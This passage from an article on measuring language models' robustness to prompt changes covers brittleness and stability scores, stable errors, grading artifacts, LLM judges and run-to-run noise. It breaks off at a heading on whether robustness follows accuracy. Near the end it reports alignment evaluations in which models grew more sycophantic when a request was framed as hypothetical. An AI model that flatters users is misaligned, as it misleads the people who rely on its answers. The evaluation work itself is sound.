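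Most scores based on correct answers don't show the problem either. For three quarters of the questions, the method answers every variant wrong. On each of these questions, ProSA's score and the accuracy drop are both 0, the same values a perfectly robust method would get.

The table compares this method with a much better one, also invented, on 100 questions with ten variants each. The better method answers every original question correctly, but it gets one perturbed variant wrong for each of 20 questions.

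| | Always B | Nearly always right |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 25% | 98% |
| Worst-variant accuracy | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 2.2 points |
| All-agree | 100% | 80% |
| Pairwise agreement | 1 | 0.96 |
| ProSA's score (0 is best) | 0 | 0.04 |
| Brittleness score (0% is best) | 0% | 92% |

Always answering B does better in every row except the top two. The 92% looks alarming only because the total variance is so small at 98% accuracy.

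Krippendorff's α, which corrects for agreement by chance, is an exception. If every answer is B, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no result. If the method answers A to just one of the 1,000 prompts, α is exactly 0. However, α can't detect errors that vary from question to question. A method that always picks the option after the correct one (B if A is correct, C if B is correct, and so on) would have an α of 1 and an accuracy of 0%.

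Real methods are rarely this crude, but a model may well repeat a common misconception under every wording of a question. Voting over several answers can make such an error more stable.

### A better model can look more brittle

The brittleness score can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model answers four questions correctly under 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of the variants. Only the third question flips. Its marks have a variance of 0.25, so the prompt part, averaged over the four questions, is 0.0625. Average accuracy is 62.5%, which makes the total variance 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234:

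brittleness = 0.0625 / 0.234 = 27%

Now suppose the model learns the answer to the fourth question and gets it right under every variant. Accuracy rises to 87.5% and the total variance falls to 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.109:

brittleness = 0.0625 / 0.109 = 57%

The score doubled because the model stopped making a steady error, which reduced the other variation that the score divides by. Romanou and colleagues interpret a higher score for a model as meaning that the same questions flip more often, but in this example no question flips more often than before.

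The distortion can also penalise wrong answers. The total variance is largest at 50% accuracy, so for a given amount of flipping, a model scores as most stable when it gets about half its answers right. If the original model instead always got the first two questions wrong, its shares would be 0%, 0%, 50% and 0%, and its brittleness would again be 57%. Testers can avoid the distortion in both directions by reporting accuracy together with the prompt part itself, which is 0.0625 in all three cases.

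### Stable errors in real tests

Ackerman and colleagues found a clear case of an inaccurate model scoring well on stability when they tested seven models on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, had the lowest accuracy of the seven and tied for the smallest change under perturbation. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions and its change, measured as the absolute average of the normalized Cohen's h. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

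| Model | PopQA accuracy | PopQA change | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Granite-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Granite-Chat | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Llama2-Chat | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Llama3-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

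Rewording the questions changed Flan-T5-XXL's marks by almost the same amount on PopQA and BoolQ, even though it got 87% of the original questions wrong on PopQA and 92% right on BoolQ. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book is unlikely to give the right name when the question is reworded, so its marks stay at zero. On PopQA, the models that knew more had more correct answers to lose, so they appeared less robust. On BoolQ, where all seven models did well, the most accurate model also changed the least.

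Stable errors also occur in current models. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity and asked them to select genes by rules such as a significance cut-off. Each model received each prompt ten times. DESeq2, a standard statistics program, supplied the reference selection. The study measures the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common.

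| Overlap (Jaccard index) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between repeated runs, 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With the reference, 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With the reference, strict cut-off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With the reference, relaxed cut-off | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Between two wordings of a ranking request | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

When asked for the 20 borderline genes, every model selected the same genes every time, but only Gemini's selection matched the reference. Claude comes closest to the method that always answers B, because its selections were the most stable across wordings but had no overlap with the reference in any of the three selection tasks. In a separate ranking task, it named 20 genes per run that weren't in the table. Claude should be able to apply a simple cut-off, so it may not have received the table in a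 usable form. An overlap of 0 can also mean that it returned an empty list. Whatever the cause, a tester who looked only at stability would have missed the failure.

Gemini had the opposite problem on the ranking request, where changing the wording replaced most of its list. One wording emphasized statistical significance and the other effect size, so part of that change may have been appropriate. All the results come from a single table of genes.

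Agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a search function, can repeat errors too. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents built on four models with 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several passages. Each agent ran on each question ten times with the same input. Mehta counted a case (one model on one question) as consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

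Mehta classed 36 questions as hard because fewer than 40% of the runs answered them correctly. Of the 61 consistent cases on these questions, the automatic grading marked 52 wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors, or roughly 60% of the consistent cases. This high rate is partly expected, because a question counted as hard only if the models usually failed it, but it still shows that an agent can take nearly the same steps ten times and be wrong.

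### Consistency often accompanies correctness

Over all 200 questions, consistent agents were right much more often than inconsistent ones. The last column gives the share of all questions where a model was consistent but its most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 10.0% |
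| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.5% |

Part of this gap arises because agents are both more consistent and more accurate on easy questions. Mehta therefore compared questions of similar difficulty. Among the 132 easy questions, consistent cases were still more accurate by 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5. Claude showed no such difference, but it had little room to show one because it answered more than 90% of these questions correctly in both groups.

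Users can exploit this link by accepting an answer only if several runs agree on it. With three runs, this raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88% for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one point. Agreement can't filter out errors that recur in every run, which made up about 61% of the errors for Claude, the more consistent model, and 25% for Llama. If that pattern holds more widely, disagreement between runs will reveal fewer mistakes as models become more consistent.

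Repeatability is also only loosely related to accuracy when testers compare whole models. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had open models list the rules, conditions and other parts of a prompt, most of which were explicitly labelled. The study compared the lists from repeated identical calls with each other and with the true labels. The least repeatable model, gpt-oss:120b, was also the least accurate. Its lists had an average overlap of 0.39, and it found 60% of the labelled parts. However, Mistral Large 3 was slightly more repeatable than the much smaller Ministral 3, with an overlap of 0.80 compared with 0.77, but found fewer of the labelled parts, 84% compared with 94%.

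A tester who chose between the two Mistral models by stability would get the less accurate one. The two models differ in overlap by 0.03, which is well within the uncertainty, so the choice would be close to random. Across seven models, the correlation between stability and correctness ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, depending on how correctness was measured. None of these correlations was statistically significant when Sarkar left out gpt-oss:120b.

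### Reporting accuracy and splitting the questions

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy beside every stability score. This exposes a method that always answers B, and would have exposed Claude's gene lists. But the two averages don't show which questions a method gets wrong. The two invented methods below both have an accuracy of 60% and an all-agree score of 80% on 100 questions.

| Number of questions | Method A | Method B |
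|---|---|---|
| Right under every variant | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong under every variant, always with the same answer | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong under every variant, with different answers | 20 | 0 |
| Right under half the variants | 0 | 20 |

Rewording a question never changes whether method A gets it right, but it does change whether method B does on a fifth of the questions. To see this, a tester has to split the questions into those a method gets right under every wording, those it gets wrong under every wording, and those where the result depends on the wording. The first group's share of all questions is the worst-variant accuracy, which consistently wrong answers can't raise.

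The split also works on the earlier examples. A method that always answers B is always right on 25% of the questions and always wrong on 75%. When the four-question model learns its last answer, the always-right share rises from 50% to 75%, the always-wrong share falls from 25% to 0%, and the flipping share stays at 25%. The split therefore shows the improvement, while the brittleness score does not.

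The table further divides the always-wrong questions by whether the wrong answer stays the same. A user who reworded the keystroke question from the first section would get a different total and notice that something was wrong. Asking again about the capital of Australia would produce the same wrong answer, Sydney, and make it seem more certain.

Like worst-variant accuracy, the shares depend on the number of variants, so they are comparable only between methods tested on the same variants. A question with one mistake in fifty variants is in the same group as one the method gets right on half of them, so a tester should also report how often the method is right on the questions that flip.

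### Scoring only the questions first answered correctly

Another remedy is to leave out the questions that a model got wrong to begin with. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, define robustness as

robustness = (1 / |C|) × Σ<sub>i in C</sub> (share of perturbed variants of question i answered correctly)

C is the set of questions the model answered correctly in their original form, and |C| is the number of questions in it. Using C is meant to stop consistently wrong models from getting high scores. This works for a model that gets everything wrong, because C is then empty and the study gives the model a robustness of 0.

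The formula still gives a perfect robustness score of 1 to the method that always answers B. It leaves out the method's stable errors and counts only the quarter of the questions whose answer happens to be B, which the method also gets right in every perturbed variant.

The formula also scores each model on a different set of questions. Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on 975 questions from four datasets, with three perturbations per question: a synonym, a reordered sentence and a round-trip translation through French. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 78% of the original questions correctly, and Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, answered 43% correctly. Claude's robustness of 0.895 is therefore based on about 763 questions, and Phi-2's 0.609 on about 415.

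On the study's MMLU questions, this produced a doubtful ranking. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had a higher robustness score than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.876 against 0.845) but lower accuracy (38% against 45%). The scores come from about 86 questions for Qwen and 101 for Gemini, and easier questions on average could alone explain Qwen's lead in robustness.

A stability score can be misleading, as in this invented example with one perturbed copy of each question. Method A answers 40 easy questions correctly and stays right on all 40 after the perturbation. Method B answers the same 40 and another 40 harder ones correctly, and stays right on all the easy questions and 30 of the harder ones.

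| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Originally right | 40 | 80 |
| Still right after the perturbation | 40 | 70 |
| Robustness on its own correct questions | 100% | 87.5% |
| Robustness on questions both got right | 100% | 100% |

Method B does at least as well on every question, yet its score is lower because it originally answered harder ones correctly. Comparing the methods only on questions that both originally answered correctly removes this penalty. It also discards the harder questions, so the tester should still report how many answers remain right in total.

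Chance can also lower the score, because Şenol and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly under any wording. If its first answer is right, the question enters C, and the model then gets the perturbed variants wrong 40% of the time even though the wording has no effect. Changes from wrong to right don't offset these errors, because the formula ignores them. They also count a perturbation that their software couldn't produce as a wrong answer, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the model.

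### Tests in which the answer should change

A stable answer is a good sign only if it depends on the question. To check this, testers can change the question's meaning so that the correct answer changes. If the cafeteria buys 10 more apples instead of 6, the answer should go from 9 to 13. A model that has memorized 9 would pass typo tests but fail this one. Shuffling the options is enough to catch a method that always answers B, because it will still answer B when the correct letter changes.

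*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) applies both kinds of change to questions about natural hazards. Its dataset has 1,412 questions that engineers and planners might ask, such as how a city's electricity grid would cope with a hurricane. Paraphrasing a question should leave the advice similar, while replacing the hazard or the location should change it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 gave similar answers to paraphrases, with average similarities of 0.86 to 0.89. When the hazard or location changed, Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's.

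Gemini would do better on a pure stability score because its answers changed less. But Shomee and colleagues suggest that its answers were more generic, which fits their separate finding that GPT-4o gave more specific details. Some overlap is legitimate, since clearing drains is sensible advice for both a hurricane and a coastal flood. The dataset also has no reference answers for judging the new advice, so a model that switched from good advice to bad would pass.

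In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use a permutation test to tell a real response to a changed prompt from random variation. They collect several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed one, and convert each into an embedding. They then calculate how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the new answers. If the change has no effect, these two sets of similarities should look alike. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

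Rauba and colleagues applied the test to recommendations about heart disease. Some changes to the patient's record, such as a different name, should not affect the recommendation. Others should, such as a new cholesterol value that moves the patient into another risk group. The two error measures are:

false positive rate = irrelevant changes that shifted the answers / all irrelevant changes

true positive rate = relevant changes that shifted the answers / all relevant changes

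A good model has a low false positive rate and a high true positive rate. Both depend on the p-value threshold at which the tester declares a shift. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes both rates in one number. An AUC of 1 means the test separates relevant from irrelevant changes perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. A model that gives every patient the same recommendation would score 0.5, although it is perfectly stable.

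The best model was Phi-3 when the tester accepted a false positive rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B when the tester accepted 5%. Rauba and colleagues recommend using the AUC only to compare models on the same task, because its value depends on which changes the tester chooses.

In another experiment, they added a role to a healthcare question, expecting the answers to stay the same for medical roles and to change for roles such as comedian or child. GPT-4's answers shifted detectably for none of the four medical roles and two of the four others. Gemma-2-9B's answers shifted detectably for three of the medical roles and none of the others. A tester who used only the non-medical roles and looked only for stability would have preferred Gemma.

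Tests of this kind can be unfair to a model if the change is too weak to justify a new answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) therefore grades the strength of each change from 0, which gives no reason for a new answer, to 3, which clearly shifts support from one option to another. Strength differs from severity, since replacing one number can score 3 and rewriting the whole question can score 0.

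An LLM judge graded the strength of the edits, and its grades for edited questions had a correlation of 0.89 with a human annotator's. Embedding distance had a correlation of about −0.10 with the human grades, so it was useless for grading strength. The team also graded edits from an earlier study, which had inserted a mistake into one step of a model's written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In every dataset, more than half of these edits had a strength of only 0 or 1. A model that kept its answer after such a weak edit may have been right to do so.

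Le and colleagues then measured how often four small open models changed their answers at each strength. They count any change of answer as a flip, even from one wrong answer to another. Their overall score is the flip rate at strength 3 minus the flip rate at strength 0. For edits to the question, the score ranged from 12.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B on a set of sports questions to 68.5 points for Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The models often changed more than 20% of their answers even at strength 0. The team suggests that the score on the sports questions was low because the model may have seen them in training and memorized the answers. Memorization would also make a model look robust to typos.

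Subtracting the two flip rates penalizes both a method that never changes its answer and one that changes it at random. Four invented methods on a four-option test show that it doesn't penalize a method for being wrong.

| Method | Flip rate at strength 0 | Flip rate at strength 3 | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 25% |
| Guesses at random | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 25% |
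| Picks the option after the correct one | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 0% |
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 100% |

The AUC has the same problem. A model that recommended treatment only to the patients who didn't need it could still get a perfect score, because its answers would change exactly when they should. Where the tester knows the new correct answer, it is safer to count a question as passed only if the model correctly answers the original, a variant with the same meaning and a variant with a changed meaning. This is easy for arithmetic, because a program can calculate the answer for any number of apples. For hazard advice, an expert would have to write or check a new reference answer for every change.

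## How much measured sensitivity comes from grading errors and random variation?

Robustness scores don't correct for grading errors or random variation in the answers in the table. A grader can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model phrased it, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Either can be mistaken for sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

### How a change of format becomes a wrong answer

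Many benchmarks use a program to extract the answer from a model's reply, for example by searching for "The answer is" followed by a letter. If the correct answer is B, and the model writes "The answer is B" with one template and "I'd go with B" with another, the program finds an answer only in the first reply and marks the second wrong. The results then show a change between templates even though the model chose the same option both times.

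Word overlap, another common way to score short answers, has a milder version of this problem. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues) gives the example of a model that answers "Fifty years" when the reference answer is "50 years". Only one of the two words matches, so the reply scores 0.5.

In likelihood scoring, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without reading a reply. This works well if the model is about to write a letter. But suppose a template requires a reply such as "I have chosen option B". The model might assign a probability of 0.98 to "I", 0.0004 to "A", 0.0001 to "B" and almost nothing to the other letters. The scorer would pick A, even if the full reply would have ended in B. Testers often divide by the total probability of the permitted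 answers, which would turn these tiny probabilities into a confident-looking 80% for A and 20% for B.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers gave Qwen3 models a short note on a passage and a multiple-choice question about the passage. They asked the models to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer correctly from the note alone, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The models tended to answer the multiple-choice question first instead. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter from A to D, and the five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10<sup>−15</sup>.

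The scorer still returned a forecast every time. The forecasts predicted whether a reader would be right no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.49 across three Qwen3 models. When the team began the models' replies with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

Guo and colleagues propose a check that works for any likelihood-scored test, not just the few that quote one question inside another. The tester adds up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens and treats a total below one half as a warning. They also note that the option-ranking metric in Sclar and colleagues' study of prompt formats ignores all probability outside the options. Some of the large format effects in that study could therefore come from the scoring.

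### The same benchmarks under two graders

Hua and colleagues tested how much of the reported sensitivity disappears with a better grader. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three small commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The others were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

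GPT-4o helped write 12 templates for each benchmark, except that the multiple-choice benchmarks shared one set. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, whether the options had letters or numbers, and the requested reply format, but the questions stayed the same. The models always chose the most likely next token, as at a temperature of 0.

The team used rule-based grading where possible. They used likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice tests and word overlap for NarrativeQA. For MATH, a program extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. They also graded all six benchmarks with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched, so it didn't need to solve the question.

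The largest difference was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest accuracy under likelihood scoring is about what guessing would achieve, as expected if the scorer was picking up tiny probabilities instead of the model's choice.

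The grader also affected which models looked best. The table gives the rank correlation between the model orderings under two templates, averaged over every pair of templates, followed by two results from a check by human annotators. The fourth column is the share of questions on which one model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The last column is Cohen's κ between the judge and the annotators, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

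| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rule | Rank correlation, judge | Same result under all 12 templates | Judge–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% | 0.67 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% | 0.98 |

The correlations in the first three rows cover only the four open models, because likelihood scoring wasn't applicable to the commercial ones. With all seven models, the judge's correlations rise to between 0.90 and 0.95, but there are no rule-based figures to compare them with. When only four models are ranked, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The order therefore rarely changed on ARC-Challenge (0.92) but still changed considerably on GPQA (0.50). Models with nearly equal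 scores can easily swap places, so the low correlation on GPQA doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy changed much.

On MATH, the rule did as well as the judge because it accepted equivalent expressions. Rule-based grading is therefore adequate if the rule accepts the different forms of a correct answer.

Two older models showed the same effect, so it isn't explained simply by newer models being less sensitive to prompt changes. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to the judge raised average accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points. For the first Mistral-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.0 points.

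### Stable averages, changing answers

For the human check, three students who didn't know the topic of the study marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. Hua and colleagues conclude that the template has minimal impact on whether answers are correct.

That claim is too strong for GPQA, where Gemma-2's result changed with the template on 24 of the 50 questions. Even on MATH, GPT-4.1-mini's result changed on about a third of the questions. Average accuracy can still stay steady because changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right. With 12 templates, even a modest error rate under each one can change the result on many questions.

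A tester comparing models by average accuracy may therefore need only a few prompt templates and a good grader. A user with one difficult science question has less reason to trust the answer, because another wording could well produce a different one.

### Why Brittlebench found larger drops

In Brittlebench, word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by several points, and padding lowered some models' accuracy much more. These drops are compatible with Hua and colleagues' results because the two studies changed different parts of the prompt. Hua and colleagues reworded the template and left the question intact, while Brittlebench also damaged the text of the question. The two studies' results for rewording are similar, since paraphrasing did little harm in Brittlebench except to GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in both studies, so neither tests how well models handle the variety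 of human phrasing.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain the harm done by typos. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that typos did far more harm in the text needed for a solution than in irrelevant text. Grading errors caused by the format of the replies should have been about equally common in both cases.

It is less clear why padding lowered measured accuracy. A few quotation marks around a prompt leave the question readable, but they could change the form of the reply. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a wrong letter from a correct letter that the grader failed to find. Padding lowered performance even more, by up to 27%, when the prompt contained solved examples. Regrading the replies to padded prompts with an LLM judge would show how much of this loss comes from wrong answers.

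### Errors made by the judge

An LLM judge handles unexpected formats better, but it can also make errors. Its agreement with the students was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67. The students agreed with one another only slightly more there (0.69), so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct answer about a story.

The choice of judge can also change the measured sensitivity. When Hua and colleagues graded ARC-Challenge again with GPT-4o-mini, the standard deviations of six models changed by at most 0.2 points, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. Gemini had graded its own answers in the first test, although the figures don't establish that this caused the difference.

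A lenient judge can hide real sensitivity. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compares a Qwen model's judgments with human ones on 1,288 short answers. For every type of answer except dates, the judge accepted more than half of the answers that exact matching had rejected. Exact matching had been wrong to reject some of these, but the judge was more lenient than people about occupations, where an answer might list more or fewer jobs than the reference. If a judge accepted every answer, its scores would show no sensitivity at all. Lower variance therefore doesn't show that a new grader is better unless people also check its judgments.

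Random errors by the judge have the opposite effect, and they distort some scores more than others. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly under all 12 templates, but the judge misreads 2% of replies at random. The model's average measured accuracy on these questions falls by only 2 points, but about 22% of them appear to flip, because the chance of at least one misreading in 12 replies is 1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>.

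Judges are also sensitive to the wording of their own prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models chose the better of two replies under two judging prompts with the same meaning. Over 20 trials per prompt, GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was the same under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 7 of 10. Ten questions is a very small sample, and judges in robustness tests may do better because checking a reply against a reference answer leaves less to opinion than choosing between two replies. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of sensitivity.

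Testers can limit both kinds of grading error by keeping every reply, grading it by rule and by judge, and having people read the replies where the two grades differ. Counting unreadable replies separately from wrong ones also helps. If a new template triples the number of unreadable replies, the tester should fix the grader before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Telling a prompt effect from chance

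Even with perfect grading, random variation can produce many flips when the tester runs each variant only once. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, however the tester words it. If the tester runs the original and a rewording once each, the chance that one result is right and the other wrong is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The tester would record flips on 42% of such questions, although the wording has no effect. Now suppose the rewording does have an effect and lowers the model's success rate to 40%. The chance of a flip becomes

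0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

A flip on one question is weak evidence for either explanation, since it is likely in both cases.

The solution is to run the unchanged prompt several times and measure how often its own results differ. This gives the flip rate to expect from chance, 42% in the example. It is better to repeat the reworded prompt as well, because its results may be more variable than those of the original. For success rates p and q under the two prompts,

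flip rate between prompts − average flip rate within each prompt = (p − q)<sup>2</sup>

In the example, repeated runs of the original differ 42% of the time and repeated runs of the rewording differ 48% of the time, an average of 45%. The flip rate between the two prompts is 54%, which exceeds that average by 0.09, or 0.3 squared. So although the rewording lowers the success rate by 30 points, chance accounts for 45 of the 54 points in the flip rate, or 83%.

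This control matters most for scores that count flips, such as ProSA's score and the brittleness score, because random flips don't cancel out in them as they do in average accuracy. Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test to make a similar comparison for free text, which may not be marked right or wrong.

### How much results vary between identical runs

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by repeating identical tests. The team tried ten prompting methods on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and also gave 12 reasoning models a direct prompt. The six tasks included programming, arithmetic puzzles and sonnet writing, and the team aimed for 30 runs of each combination of model, prompting method and task.

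Scores varied enough between runs to change rankings. On HotpotQA, the best prompting method outscored its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored its nearest rival in 88%. In a test that ran each method once, the best prompting method would therefore have failed to outscore its rival almost a quarter of the time.

More runs narrow the uncertainty quickly at first and then more slowly. For the prompting methods, the typical 95% confidence interval was about 5 points wide after 3 runs, 2.3 points after 10 and 1.7 points after 30. A tester looking for a 5-point difference would gain much more from the first ten runs than from the next twenty.

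Most of the run-to-run variation occurred on individual questions. When Potamitis and colleagues broke down the variance in question-level scores, shifts affecting a whole run accounted for only about 1%. About a quarter of the variance remained after they accounted for the task, the method or model, the question and the output length. That remainder largely reflects changes on the same question from one run to the next. It suggests that chance could make up a substantial part of Brittlebench's brittleness scores, but it can't simply be subtracted from them because the models, tasks and definitions of total variance all differ.

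Setting the temperature to 0 didn't eliminate random variation in scores. In a test of three prompting methods on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. All three methods involve several calls to the model, so a small difference in an early call can grow, and some methods also include random steps of their own. These results alone don't show that the answer to a single question at temperature 0 is equally unpredictable.

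In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt, with no deliberate randomness (temperature 0). With the standard prompt, GPT-4o answered 17.7% of the questions correctly in most runs but not all. Some of the GPQA flips in the students' check may also come from this variation between runs, since that study didn't repeat any template unchanged.

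The 100 repeats also showed prompt effects far too large to be chance. Meincke and colleagues compared a prompt beginning "Please answer" with one beginning "I order you to answer". GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These effects largely cancelled over the whole dataset, leaving no significant difference between the two prompts. Repeated runs can therefore confirm or rule out sensitivity on particular questions.

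### Fixing the grader does not remove the noise

Grading errors and random variation need separate remedies. Potatmitis and colleagues clarified the answer format in their prompts, made their answer extraction more tolerant, and reran the ten methods. Every method's score rose, but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide.

| Method | Original prompts and extraction | Improved prompts and extraction |
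|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.106 | 0.313 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 0.276 | 0.398 |
| Self-consistency | 0.228 | 0.410 |

The improvements cut chain-of-thought prompting's lead over direct prompting from 17 points to 8.5. They also closed the 5-point gap by which self-consistency had trailed a single chain of thought. A comparison of prompting methods can therefore depend heavily on how well the prompts and the extraction suit each method. The team changed the prompts and the extraction at the same time, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from better grading and how much from better answers.

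The same ambiguity affects one of Meincke and colleagues' results. When they removed the instruction to use a fixed answer format, the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 points, but the share it answered correctly in most runs hardly changed. The model may have made more occasional mistakes without the instruction, but a grader that occasionally missed a correct but unformatted answer would produce the same pattern, because one missed answer in 100 is enough to fail a question under the stricter standard.

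A noisy grader can also add to the variation between runs. Some prompting methods have the model rate its own partial solutions and continue with the best ones. When Potatmitis and colleagues replaced those ratings with an exact check on an arithmetic puzzle, scores rose and varied less. An LLM judge graded one of their six tasks, and they caution that part of the variation on that task may come from the judge.

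### Repeated runs in alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended, such as whether it is honest or tells users what they want to hear. They need the same control, because a model that seems dishonest under one wording might seem honest under another. In July 2026, a team on a five-day project tested 14 models on three such evaluations, for honesty, attempts to persuade users, and sycophancy. They ran each original prompt 20 times to measure chance variation, and each of its 26 variations 4 times. The variations ranged from typos and formatting to changes in tone and framing.

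The results were largely inconclusive. Most variations had different effects on different models and evaluations, and the team found no clear link between a model's capability and its sensitivity. Changes in tone or framing didn't have consistently larger effects than changes in formatting. Many scores on the original prompts were already near 0 or 1, so they couldn't move much further toward that limit.

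Two results on sycophancy were clearer. The variations changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the original did, and this pattern was weaker in the other two evaluations. Presenting the request as hypothetical also consistently made the models more sycophantic. The effect was larger for less capable models, although that trend came largely from a few weak Llama models. It is debatable whether this effect shows a lack of robustness, since a hypothetical request arguably has a different meaning.

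The small sample limits all of these results. The study used only seven original prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation only four times. If a model replies dishonestly half the time, the share of dishonest replies in four runs will typically be off by about 25 percentage points through chance alone. More runs would reduce that error, but testing whether the findings extend beyond these seven prompts would require more original prompts.

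## Does robustness tell us anything that accuracy does not?

If the most accurate model or prompting method were always the most robust, testers could measure accuracy alone. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argue that models become robust on a task once they master it, so measuring robustness separately may deserve less effort. Romanou and colleagues hold the opposite view, that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone".

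### The evidence that robustness follows accuracy

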